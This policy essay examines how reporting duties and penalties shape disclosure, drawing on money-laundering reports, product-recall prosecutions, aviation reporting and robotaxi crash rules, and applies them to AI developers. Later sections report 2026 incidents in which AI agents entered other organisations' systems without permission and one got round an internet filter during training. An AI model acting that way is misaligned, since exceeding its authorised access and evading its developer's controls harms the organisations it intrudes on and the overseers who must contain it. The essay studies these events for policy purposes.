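Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, models how banks report suspected money laundering. In his model, a bank can examine a transfer, get an imperfect sign of whether it is criminal, and then decide whether to report it. The bank can't explain all its reasons in a short report, so the government learns only that the bank found the transfer suspicious. If the government later proves that an unreported transfer was laundering, it fines the bank. The bank faces no penalty for reporting an innocent customer, such as the former senator Bob Dole, whom a bank once wrongly reported.

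Suppose 50 of 1,000 transfers are criminal and the bank judges each transfer correctly 80% of the time. It will suspect 40 of the criminal transfers and 190 innocent ones. If it reports those 230, about 17% of the reports are correct, which gives investigators a reasonable place to start. If it reports all 1,000, only 5% are correct, the same rate the government would expect from choosing transfers at random.

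Whether the bank reports everything depends on the fine. Say it costs €10 to look at a transfer and €100 to report one, and the government would uncover one in ten of the criminal transfers that the bank doesn't report. Takáts's formulas then give three results:

| Fine for a missed report | What the bank does |
| --- | --- |
| below €8,250 | doesn't look at transfers |
| between €8,250 and €77,000 | looks, and reports what seems suspicious |
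| above €77,000 | reports everything |

The bank in this model can be fined for laundering it never looked for, so it is liable for what it should have known. If the fine is low, the bank remains ignorant of the laundering. As fines rise, successful prosecutions first increase and then fall back to where they started, because very high fines make the bank's reports useless. Takáts calls this an "information Laffer curve", after the curve in economics on which raising a tax too far brings in less money.

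Surprisingly, the more harm laundering does, the lower the fine should be. The government investigates more when the crime is more serious, which already gives the bank more reason to report. If the government found two in ten of the unreported cases instead of one, the upper limit in the example would fall to €38,500. A fine of €50,000, which worked well before, would now make the bank report everything. Takáts points out that the bank is an honest informant whose judgement the government needs, unlike the criminals whom economists often recommend deterring with very high penalties.

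High fines are less likely to make a company report everything if it can judge accurately which events matter. If the bank were right 95% of the time, it would start reporting everything only once the fine exceeded €362,000. A clear definition of an incident has much the same effect, because the company can be more confident about which events it may leave out.

### Evidence from banks and websites

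Takáts compares his model with American figures. Banks filed about 20,000 more suspicious activity reports each year between 1997 and 2000, and about 45,000 more each year between 2001 and 2004. Fines from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the agency that receives the reports, rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. The agency complained that banks had begun to file reports "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

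This fits the theory but doesn't prove it. Prosecutors may have had other priorities after the attacks of September 2001, and a report can help the police without leading to a money laundering charge. Takáts himself calls the evidence scattered.

Italian data suggest that stricter enforcement doesn't have to make reports worse. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks before and after an inspection with banks that hadn't had one. Inspected banks filed more reports afterwards, especially when the authorities took some action following the inspection, and the increase wasn't limited to low-quality reports. The difference from the American experience may arise because an inspector can see how a bank makes its decisions, whereas a fine for a missed report reflects only the result, though the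 study wasn't designed to compare the two.

The REPORT Act, a newer example, widened the duty to report and raised the fines. Since 2024, services have had to report child sex trafficking and online enticement, which means attempts to lure children into sexual acts. In 2025, enticement reports rose by 158% to 1.4 million, and trafficking reports rose by 323%. Shehan (2026), testifying for NCMEC in the Senate, said the new duty was showing for the first time how widespread trafficking was online.

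Meta agrees that the law caused part of the surge, but says it made urgent cases harder for the police to identify. In September 2025 Meta and NCMEC created a separate category for less serious conversations, so that these wouldn't go straight to investigators. A coding error at NCMEC sent them there anyway until January 2026. According to Meta, fixing the error reduced the number of reports reaching the police task forces by roughly 45%, excluding reports about abuse images.

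The wider duty seems to have uncovered real crimes and also produced a lot of paperwork. The totals don't show how much of the increase came from each, or how much was due to the higher fines, which took effect at the same time. NCMEC marked about 53,000 of the 2025 reports, roughly one in 400, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger.

AI companies can file many reports that contain little useful information. In 2025, Amazon's AI division sent more than 1.1 million reports of suspected abuse images in data for training models. NCMEC says that none contained useful information about an offender or victim. These reports made up nearly three quarters of all those connected with generative AI. NCMEC counted about 182,000 reports in which offenders had possessed, made or tried to make such images with AI.

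NCMEC wrote that companies boast about how many reports they send while millions of those reports "lack basic information", according to a letter quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). Senator Grassley then questioned eight companies that had sent 81% of the year's reports, according to The Record's *Senator launches inquiry into tech giants*. NCMEC later told him that all eight had significantly improved, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. Both Grassley and NCMEC had reasons to call the inquiry a success. Still, the companies apparently sent better reports because a senator had begun to check them, even though nobody had lowered the fines.

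### A duty that limits both faults

Takáts suggests lowering fines, exempting banks that report well from fines for a period, and charging a fee for each report. A fee seems a poor idea for frontier AI. California's law requires only a few companies to report and defines incidents narrowly, and an office that gets a dozen reports a month can read them all, so too few reports are a bigger worry there than too many. That could change if a law covered thousands of deployers or let companies send reports automatically, as Amazon did.

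The most promising design would heavily penalize a company that skipped required checks or hid their results, but impose a light penalty or none on a company that did the checks properly and misjudged a borderline case. An authority would set a minimum standard for testing and monitoring, update it often and inspect whether companies meet it. The duty to act would begin when a company has facts that support a reasonable belief that its system is dangerous, or when the required checks would have given it those facts.

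Reports would state how serious the danger is and how sure the company is of it. California and New York already let developers amend a report, so developers can file one before they are certain. The authority would also have to tell companies which reports were useful, as Grassley and NCMEC did.

This design costs money even when nothing is wrong. If the required tests had a net cost of 5 in the running example, the expected cost of a release would rise from 22 to 27, and the company would release 73 of its hundred possible systems instead of 78. If it could avoid knowing about dangers, it would release 90, and the cost to society per release would be 100 instead of 45. The tests would therefore be well worth having. But some of the five systems the company drops because of the tests would be harmless, and small developers would drop more, because a test costs them about as much as it costs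 a large company.

Developers would also go unpunished for missing some dangers. A developer that had done every required check would have little legal reason to look for unusual dangers, and the first victims of something like the hospital attacks might find that no developer had broken the rules. Stricter liability for missed dangers would give developers a reason to keep looking, but also a reason to report everything they saw. Legislators would have to accept some missed dangers to avoid too many unnecessary reports, or the reverse.

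## What a prison sentence adds to a fine

The developer's calculation involved only money, which a company can pay. A prison sentence has to be served by someone who worked for the company, and who will probably lose their career as well.

An employee must serve a prison sentence herself, but her employer can often take over a fine, either by reimbursing her or, where the law forbids that, by paying her more the next year. Insurance for managers also commonly covers their legal defence, at least until their conviction is final.

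Some companies try to recover their fines from the managers responsible. CMS's *Board liability for antitrust fines?* (2025) describes a case about a stainless steel cartel in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice indicated that German law doesn't prevent this and asked the European Court of Justice whether EU law does. Even if it is allowed, a manager can repay only what she owns, which would cover very little of a fine in the hundreds of millions.

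Prison also threatens people whose company has no money. Managers who expect their company to fold have little reason to fear its fines. Royal Sovereign, an American importer, sold more than 33,000 air conditioners with a motor that could short-circuit. *Criminal Sentencing in Royal Sovereign Case Underscores Staggering Consequences* (Retail Consumer Products Law, 2026) links them to more than 40 fires and one death. The company pleaded guilty to wilfully failing to report the danger, and in April 2026 a court fined it $8 million and ordered it to pay about $396,000 in restitution (Peters & Peters, *Royal Sovereign International Inc. fined for wilfully failing to report*, 2026). But the company was already defunct when it pleaded guilty (Greene, *When Silence Speaks*), so the government may never collect much of this money.

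Polinsky and Shavell argued in a 1993 article on employee liability that companies can't punish their own staff severely enough to make state punishment unnecessary. The worst an employer can normally do is dismiss an employee, and losing her job may be a small loss to her compared with the harm she could cause.

### A manager with a small share of the profit

Suppose the company in the earlier calculation is considering releasing a system worth €60 million to it, and has a duty to intervene if the system proves dangerous. The company expects the release to cost it €22 million, so its expected gain is €38 million. Other people bear a further €18 million of expected harm, which reduces the expected gain to society to €20 million.

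The manager who must approve the release gets a bonus of 0.05% of the company's expected gain, or €19,000. She means to obey the law, but she could overlook something, or a court could later mistake a reasonable judgement for gross negligence. If she sees a one-in-200 chance of going to prison, and prison would be as bad for her as losing €5 million, her expected loss is €25,000. That is more than her bonus, so she blocks the release. To make the company itself drop the system, legislators would have to add €38 million to its expected costs.

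She would apply the same test to every system and approve only those from which the company expects to gain more than €50 million. The company would release 28 of the hundred possible systems instead of 78. The net gain to society, not counting any public benefit or the cost of imprisonment, would fall from €1,638 million to €1,288 million.

With a bonus of 0.1%, though, she would approve any system with an expected gain above €25 million. The company would release 53 systems, for a net gain of about €1,776 million. That is better than with no threat of prison, because without it the company releases some systems that harm other people by more than the company gains. So whether the threat of prison helps or hurts can depend on the bonus rate in her contract, which legislators will never see.

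The company can't insure her against prison, but it could also pay her to take the risk by raising her bonus on the €60 million system to more than €25,000, which would cost it almost nothing. But few directors would want a jury to learn of such an arrangement, and the manager who accepts it may be the one who worries least about the law.

She can also order more checks before approving a release. Suppose another safety review would cost the company €2 million and cut her risk of prison to one in 1,000. It would reduce her bonus by €1,000 but her expected loss by €20,000, so she orders the review and approves the release. She would do this even if the review produced only signed paperwork that helped her in court. I expect most managers would order extra checks before they started blocking profitable projects. If so, the threat of prison mainly leads to more checks, some of which protect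 only the manager.

### The leather-spray directors

The German directors had responded to the reports of sick customers. According to the Bundesgerichtshof, the company reversed a change in the amount of silicone oil, later removed the oil altogether, and went back to its former supplier of another ingredient. In April 1981 it stopped making and selling some of the sprays, but resumed after a few days because its own laboratory had found nothing. At the May meeting the chief chemist told the directors that nothing suggested the sprays were toxic and that there was therefore no reason for a recall.

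Prosecutors charged the directors with causing bodily injury, so they didn't need a special offence of failing to recall a product. The trial court in Mainz found the directors negligent for four early injuries and fined them. For the 38 injuries after the meeting, it convicted them of the more serious crime of dangerous bodily injury. Two directors of the parent company and the head of one sales subsidiary received suspended prison terms, while the head of the other subsidiary got only a fine. Neither subsidiary head had made the May decision, but both adopted it for their own companies.

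The trial court also fined the chemist for aiding the crime, but the Bundesgerichtshof acquitted him. The people with the power to order a recall remained guilty, even though they had followed his advice. If courts treated AI companies the same way, executives who kept a dangerous model running would face more legal risk than the safety researcher who wrongly told them it was safe.

The four directors of the parent company each ran a separate department, covering chemistry, technical matters and purchasing, administration, and sales. The court held that this division did not reduce their responsibility once a mass-produced product was injuring customers, because the crisis concerned the whole company. It also didn't matter that one director dominated the others.

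The directors also could not excuse themselves by citing the cost of a recall, damage to the company's reputation, or the authorities' view at the time that milder measures were enough. The sprays brought in only 6 to 8% of the parent company's turnover. The judges left open whether a company might be excused if customers risked only minor harm and a recall threatened its survival. A developer that earns nearly all its income from one model might try this argument, but the argument would fail if the danger was as serious as attacks on hospitals.

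No one served time, and the recall took place almost seven years before the final judgment. The case is therefore good evidence of what a court can demand of managers, but not of whether fear of prison makes them act sooner.

### The Gree executives

According to prosecutors, Charley Loh and Simon Chu knew they could face criminal charges. They ran and partly owned two California companies that imported dehumidifiers made by Gree Zhuhai, a Chinese manufacturer. American importers must "immediately" tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission about a defect that could create a substantial hazard. The duty also applies to individual directors and officers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Corporate Executives Sentenced in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution for Failure to Report*.

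The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Objections to Presentence Report and Sentencing Memorandum* (2024) gives the fullest account of what they did. In July 2012 the two men saw a YouTube video of one of their dehumidifiers burning. Over the next weeks they gave company officers copies of the Commission's recall handbook and discussed the civil and criminal penalties for not reporting. On 19 September they met representatives of the manufacturer, confirmed the defects and agreed to "handle it cold" for six to nine months.

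An outside laboratory then confirmed that the machines were a serious hazard, and the executives' lawyer warned them that they had to report it. They kept selling, and their companies sold 285,596 dehumidifiers between January and April 2013. When the executives finally reported, in March and April, they left out the defects and claimed that the machines were "safe for use as intended". They stopped selling the machines in June, and the two men later received more than $6 million in bonuses for their work on dehumidifiers. A recall followed in September. The recalled machines, which include some sold by other companies, have been involved in more than 450 reported fires.

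In November 2023 a jury convicted Loh and Chu of conspiracy to defraud the United States and of failing to report, but acquitted them of wire fraud, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Corporate Executives Convicted in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution for Failure to Report*. Prosecutors wanted ten years for each. In June 2025 the judge gave Loh 40 months and Chu 38, with fines of $12,000 and $5,000. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Amended Judgment and Probation/Commitment Order* (2025) shows that Loh's sentence was 40 months on each of two counts, served at the same time, and that he had to surrender by 15 September 2025, almost exactly thirteen years after the meeting. Both men appealed, according to Cooley's *First-Ever Sentencing of Corporate Executives for Failure to Report* (2025).

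The personal fines came to less than 0.3% of the bonuses, so prison was by far the heavier punishment. One of the importing companies, Gree USA, pleaded guilty and was fined $500,000 as part of a $91 million settlement that also included payments to victims. The Chinese manufacturer made a deal with prosecutors to avoid a conviction. Loh's lawyer complained that the manufacturer had pressed his client to delay the recall and that its executives had escaped prosecution. A prosecutor replied that it was practically impossible to prosecute people living in China, according to Courthouse News' *California executives sent to prison for selling dangerous dehumidifiers* (2025). The threat of prison has the same limit for AI developers, since they can base their decision-makers in a country that won't extradite them.

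Loh and Chu also had more money at stake than the manager with a €19,000 bonus. They owned part of the business and stood to lose a great deal from a recall, so a remote risk of prison was easier for them to accept. The founders of an AI company may be in a similar position.

### A severe penalty that rarely comes

In 2008, Congress made it a felony not to report, punishable by up to five years in prison. But when Loh and Chu discussed their legal risks in 2012, prosecutors had never brought a criminal case for this offence, though the law dated from 1972. That probably helps explain why the threat didn't persuade them.

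*Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), Daniel Nagin's review of research on crime in general, found much better evidence that a higher chance of getting caught deters people than that making long sentences longer does. Most of this research concerns street crime, and executives may plan further ahead and have more to lose. Still, an executive loses her job and reputation on conviction whether she gets one year or five, so a longer maximum sentence may add little deterrence.

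A 2014 review of research on corporate crime, by Sally Simpson and colleagues, found little reliable evidence that punishment alone deters companies or their managers. Results were more promising where authorities combined several measures, such as inspections, penalties and advice.

Prosecutors also have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, whereas a civil case usually requires only that a claim is more likely true than not. They had recorded meetings, emails, a company presentation and sworn testimony from another case to use against Loh, which is more evidence than most managers leave. Managers who fear prison may also write less down, as companies already do after cyberattacks.

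Proving that a product caused harm can be just as hard. In *BGH 2 StR 221/94* (1995), Germany's Bundesgerichtshof overturned the convictions of managers whose wood preservatives had allegedly made people ill, and scientists disagreed about the cause of the illnesses. Prosecutors who had to link a break-in to a particular AI model could face a similar dispute, which they could largely avoid by charging a failure to report instead.

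American food and drug law makes it easier to convict an individual. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse, although he had delegated the cleaning to others. His authority to prevent the violation was enough. He was fined $250. A similar rule for AI would stop executives from escaping blame because the work was divided among many teams. But if the rule carried a long prison sentence, it would also give them more reason to block releases, since they could be convicted for other people's mistakes.

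### Corporate caution after Sarbanes-Oxley

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Chief executives and finance chiefs of listed companies must certify their companies' financial reports. They risk up to ten years in prison if they knowingly certify a false report, and up to twenty if they do so wilfully.

In *Sarbanes-Oxley and corporate risk-taking* (2010), Leonce Bargeron, Kenneth Lehn and Chad Zutter tested whether the Act made companies more cautious. They compared listed American companies with British and Canadian ones before and after it passed. Relative to the foreign companies, the American ones spent less on research and equipment, held more cash and had steadier share prices after the Act. The changes were statistically significant and varied with a company's size, its research spending and the make-up of its board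 before the Act.

This is the closest large study to the question of whether personal liability discourages risky projects, and its results are consistent with that effect. But it can't show that the threat of prison was the cause, because the Act also required companies to assess their internal financial controls and have independent audit committees. Stock exchanges soon required most directors to be independent as well. The link with earlier board structure suggests that the new board rules caused at least some of the caution.

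Other events could also have affected American companies differently. The technology boom had just collapsed, and the scandals had made investors and directors nervous. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys also found that executives' pay depended less on performance after the Act, which would make executives less willing to take risks even if none of them feared prison. But the study may also understate the effect of certification rules, because the comparison group included Canadian companies and Canada introduced its own rules in 2004.

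The Act also doesn't punish risky investments. An executive who loses a billion dollars on a failed product and reports the loss honestly has committed no crime. The threat of prison could still discourage her from investing if she worried that a failure would bring investigators who might find something wrong in the accounts.

The study also measured financial risk to the company, not danger to the public. A company that cancels a speculative drug has become more cautious by this measure, but a company can sell a dangerous AI system without taking much financial risk if the system is reliably profitable. The results make it plausible that executives cut back when they become personally liable, but they don't support the claim that executives cut the projects most likely to hurt other people.

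Comparing Italy with Spain may eventually provide a cleaner test. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply across the EU, developers will have similar duties in both countries, but they will risk prison under Article 437-bis only in Italy. If they then withhold high-risk systems from Italy more often than from Spain, the criminal offence will be a likely explanation.

### Danish controllers and American pilots

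Besides leading managers to block too many releases, personal punishment discourages people from admitting mistakes. Danish air traffic controllers used to risk punishment if they reported their own errors, and in 2000 the head of their association explained on national television why they kept quiet. Parliament changed the law the next year to require controllers to report incidents. They could be punished for not reporting, but those who reported within 72 hours were protected from punishment and disciplinary action. The protection didn't cover accidents, sabotage or negligence due to alcohol or drugs.

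According to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (Global Aviation Information Network, 2004), the Danish air traffic control company received 980 reports in the first year, compared with about 15 the year before. Between 40 and 50 concerned aircraft that had come too close to each other, roughly three times as many as before. Most of the others were presumably about less serious events.

Chance is unlikely to explain such a large increase, but Denmark introduced protection for people who report and a penalty for not reporting at the same time, so we can't tell how much each contributed. More reports also don't prove that flying became safer.

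*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) reviews incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power, rail and healthcare. It found that few systems try both to learn from incidents and to punish those responsible, because the two aims require different designs. Mandatory systems usually cover serious harm, and the regulator generally knows which company is reporting. Voluntary systems more often collect near misses and protect the people who report them. The table compares three of the American systems with the Danish one.

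| System | Is reporting compulsory? | What protects the reporter? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Danish air traffic control | yes | no punishment for most errors reported in time | 980 reports in the first year, up from about 15 |
| US aviation (ASRS) | no | NASA removes names, and the regulator mostly can't use the reports for enforcement | more than 2 million reports since 1975 |
| US railways (C3RS) | no | NASA runs the system confidentially | only 23 of about 800 companies joined |
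| US medical products | yes, for device makers | little, since the regulator knows who is reporting | compulsory reports from device makers form about 90% of the central database |

The railway system copied the aviation one but attracted few companies, so confidentiality isn't enough if companies see no benefit in taking part. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would report as willingly as airlines do, because AI developers compete intensely and are reluctant to share technical details. The medical figures suggest that companies do report when the law requires it. Mandatory reporting can also work when it is enforced. Wei and Heim cite Kesari's finding that identity theft complaints fell by about 10% where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general.

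Fear of lawsuits matters to individuals too. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports. This is only what they said they would do, but it fits the Danish experience.

An AI law could combine these approaches by requiring the company to report serious incidents under its own name, while letting engineers report near misses confidentially to a body that cannot punish anyone. But anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation, because perhaps only six people worked on a particular model's safeguards, whereas thousands of pilots might have made a given mistake.

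### A lighter penalty for those who confess

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) that the state can reward confession without encouraging violations. Suppose a company that breaks a safety rule has a one-in-five chance of being caught and fined €50 million, so keeping quiet costs it €10 million on average. If the authority fines companies only €9 million when they confess before it discovers them, the company will confess. Breaking the rule still costs nearly as much as before, so companies have almost the same reason to obey it, and the authority can spend less on investigations.

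Robert Innes added in 1999 that early confessions let people repair the damage sooner. For a dangerous AI model, this could be the greatest benefit of confessing early, since each week of warning might protect several hospitals.

The discount for confessing has to match the chance of getting caught. If a company that confesses faces no penalty, it can break the rule, wait to see whether anything goes wrong, and confess only if it does. A prison sentence is also harder to discount than a fine. Nobody would cut a manager's two-year sentence to a fifth of its length for a prompt confession, but a prosecutor could agree to seek a fine instead of prison.

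Legislators could reserve prison for managers who deliberately hide a danger or lie about it, and protect those who report promptly from personal punishment for honest mistakes. The prosecution of Loh and Chu came close to this, because the court didn't hold them responsible for damage that happened before they knew about the defect. US prosecutors charged the robotaxi company Cruise over a false report, not the crash itself. Article 437-bis, by contrast, punishes the missing safeguard and gives no special protection to a developer who reports the danger at once.

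Punishing only concealment would largely solve the problem of the manager with the small bonus. She can't hide a danger by accident, so if she intends to be honest, her risk of prison is close to zero and she approves the €60 million system. But she also approves the systems that do more harm than good, and the company goes back to releasing 78 of the hundred. The narrower rule makes managers more truthful but gives up most of the reduction in risky releases that a broader threat of prison might have achieved.

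It also leaves a manager free to avoid learning about dangers, unless the law punishes her for skipping required tests. Protecting honest reports doesn't remove the financial motive for silence. Loh and Chu wanted to avoid the cost of a recall, which they would have faced however leniently the authorities treated them.

Protecting junior staff may therefore do more good than protecting executives. If an engineer can safely tell an authority about the hospital attacks, hiding them becomes much riskier for her manager. If her protection raises the chance of discovery from one in twenty to one in two, the manager's expected punishment rises tenfold, even if the prison sentence stays the same.

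## How AI companies have behaved so far

US prosecutors charged the robotaxi company Cruise over a false report. When Cruise filed that report, it had been required to report crashes for more than two years. Few other AI businesses have had such a duty for as long, so self-driving cars provide the longest record of how companies respond to one.

### A robotaxi company and its crash reports

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, ordered companies with automated driving or advanced driver-assistance systems to report crashes. The order applied if the system had been on within 30 seconds of the impact. A company had one day to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, involved a pedestrian or cyclist, set off an airbag or left a car needing a tow. It had to send an update after ten days. Operators of self-driving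 cars also had to report minor crashes once a month. A missed report could bring a fine of about $23,000 a day.

NHTSA amended the order in August 2021 and April 2023, and relaxed it in 2025. Since June of that year, companies have had five days instead of one to report a crash, and they don't have to report minor crashes that do less than $1,000 of damage.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next morning. Cruise staff played the video at those meetings, or tried to over a poor connection, but didn't mention the dragging. Cruise's written report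 to NHTSA left it out as well.

| Date | Authority | Consequence for Cruise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2023 | California's Department of Motor Vehicles | loses its permits for driverless cars |
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | pays $112,500 |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | pays $1.5 million and accepts at least two years of closer supervision |
| November 2024 | federal prosecutors | pays $500,000 and admits filing a false report |

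The last of these was a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors drop the charge after three years if the company keeps to the terms. In December 2024, Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding robotaxis.

The payments in the table add up to about $2.1 million. General Motors had put more than $10 billion into Cruise and expected to save over $1 billion a year by ending the service, so the fines can hardly have influenced the decision. The company blamed the time and money needed to expand, and growing competition.

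Losing the permits mattered more, and the reporting failure contributed to it. The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended them on the grounds that the cars weren't safe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The department said it had learned about the dragging from another agency, while Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. If Cruise had given a complete account on 3 October, it might have kept the permits, or the department might have suspended them sooner on safety grounds alone.

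The suspension of Cruise's permits only partly explains the end of its service. Two days later, Cruise chose to take its driverless cars off the road everywhere, including in states where it could still operate. In November 2023 it recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay still after such a collision. In 2024 it tested cars with safety drivers in Arizona and Texas. General Motors gave up on the service more than a year after the crash, when Cruise was still losing a lot of money and far behind its main rival, Waymo.

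Waymo had the same duty to report crashes and kept growing. By its own figures, its paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 150,000 in October. That duty evidently doesn't stop a company from expanding if business is going well. Authorities that can stop the cars have a more direct effect. In late 2026 Waymo temporarily took its driverless vehicles off US freeways after a ban in California, according to Rieger's *Why Canadian tech is standing against Bill C-22*.

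### Agents in other people's systems

Robotaxi companies know that they must report. In 2026, several AI agents got into other organisations' computer systems without permission, and it was much less clear whom their developers had to tell. The table also includes the false tip to the Philadelphia police because, although it wasn't an intrusion, it raised the same question of whom the developer had to tell.

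| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When those affected knew |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI agent, Medicare portal | June | August | 10 September, from OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | by 16 July, from their own investigation |
| Anthropic models, three organisations | from April | by 30 July | by 30 July, when Anthropic disclosed the intrusions publicly |
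| Anthropic model, Philadelphia police | July | late September | early October, from Anthropic |

OpenAI learned in August about the access to Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people. It then took at least ten days, and possibly as many as forty, to tell the government. The attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, became public much faster because the victim noticed it. Hugging Face announced the attack four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible.

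Ten days after OpenAI's discovery, Anthropic disclosed its three intrusions, which had happened during misconfigured tests. The Hugging Face case may have prompted Anthropic to check its own tests, but the dates alone can't prove that.

No American law clearly required any of these disclosures. California's law doesn't cover a loss of control that injures nobody, though a prosecutor might argue that agents that got round their developer's controls had deceived the developer, which can be reportable. A duty to report under the EU's Article 55 is harder to rule out, but a break-in that does no lasting damage may not count as serious harm or disruption, and reports to the AI Office aren't public. Data breach laws mostly put the duty to notify people on whoever held the data, so they might have required Hugging Face to notify its users without requiring OpenAI, whose agents broke in, to notify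 anyone.

Moran's bill would probably have covered the Medicare access, with a deadline of seven days, which OpenAI would have missed by between three days and about a month. But one to three months had passed before the company knew about the access. A deadline that starts with discovery would not have shortened that delay, so better monitoring would have helped the government more than an earlier letter.

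These cases also fit the idea that companies disclose incidents sooner when someone else is about to find out. OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face attack was public before the end of July, while the Medicare access did not become public until September. But the Hugging Face attack was also a much larger incident, which would itself be a reason to disclose it sooner.

### Why two companies paused

Both companies stopped some of their work after these incidents. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it added that it had kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

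In late September OpenAI went further and paused nearly all tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. Press Trust of India traced the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got round an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. A few days later, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

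A legal duty is the least likely explanation for these pauses. The state laws don't require a developer to stop training or withhold a model unless its own framework does. The EU's AI Office gained the power to fine developers on 2 August, about two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, so the company's lawyers may have had that in mind. But the underlying duty to reduce risks had applied for a year without causing any similar pause.

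OpenAI's own rules explain more of its behaviour. Its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards even during development once a model reaches the "Critical" capability level. On 7 August the company said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls. California's law gives these rules some legal force, though the maximum penalty is very small for OpenAI.

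However, Anthropic paused without such a firm rule. In February 2026, it had dropped its general pledge to pause development when its safeguards were inadequate. So a company can stop, at least for a few weeks, without having made a binding promise to do so.

Concern about security is the motive that best fits what the companies did. They stopped the kinds of work in which agents had got out of control, such as cyber tests and training with tools. A developer that can't contain its agents also has to worry about its own systems. OpenAI stopped the affected training run after the incident on 20 September, before the public knew about the incident.

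Concern for their reputations may explain why the companies announced so much. A company that expects legislation also has a reason to act as if some of it already applied. OpenAI's broadest pause came within hours of its disclosure about the government websites. At the time, it was trying to raise at least $30 billion from investors, a senator was investigating it, and Congress was considering new laws.

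The pauses were short, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest training run. The shelved model is a clearer example of a company cutting back on something risky. There is no public evidence that a duty to report or intervene was the reason.

### The account that OpenAI banned

Developers also have to decide what to do about dangerous users. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account whose user had been describing gun violence. According to Mother Jones' *The chilling role of ChatGPT in mass shootings and other violence* (2026), staff debated whether to tell the police. The company's leaders decided the case fell short of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm and banned the account.

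On 10 February 2026 the user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people at her home and at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. She had opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

OpenAI had no clear legal duty to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter. Canadian privacy law allows but does not require companies to disclose personal information if they see a risk of significant harm, according to Global News' *OpenAI's handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions*. California's reporting law didn't yet apply in June 2025, and the case would have fallen far below its reporting threshold anyway.

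Two weeks after the shooting, Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to Ottawa. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, then wrote to the AI minister, Evan Solomon. She said that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible "several months ago", so that it could refer a user to the police even if the conversation didn't reveal the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, it would have referred the account it banned in June. If her dates are right, OpenAI lowered its threshold before the shooting and before any minister had threatened it. After the meeting, she promised direct contacts with the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

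OpenAI seems to refer far more cases than it used to. It once referred about 15 to 30 a year, according to unnamed sources in a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*. In the third quarter of 2026 it referred more than 200, a rate of about 800 a year, or roughly 27 to 53 times the earlier rate.

The two figures may not count the same things, and the number of users has changed too. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and didn't say how many referrals led to arrests. One referral he describes led to the arrest of a Brazilian farmer, who spent 54 days in custody, accused of discussing plans to kill his son. The farmer denies guilt, and his lawyer complains that OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's side of the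 conversation.

Reporting apparently increased a lot without a new legal duty to call the police. OpenAI was under pressure from lawsuits, newspapers and ministers who threatened to regulate it, and outsiders cannot tell which mattered most.

For comparison, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the CyberTipline in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. That is about 300 times its rate of police referrals. The gap can't be used to measure the effect of the legal duty to report child abuse images, because software can recognise a known image, but a person has to judge whether a violent conversation is a plan, a story or a cry for help.

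### A duty to warn in court

British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 21 September. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI* lists the claims as negligence, aiding and abetting a mass shooting, and a defective product. The province wants money for a new school, among other things, and says one phone call to the police could have prevented the shooting.

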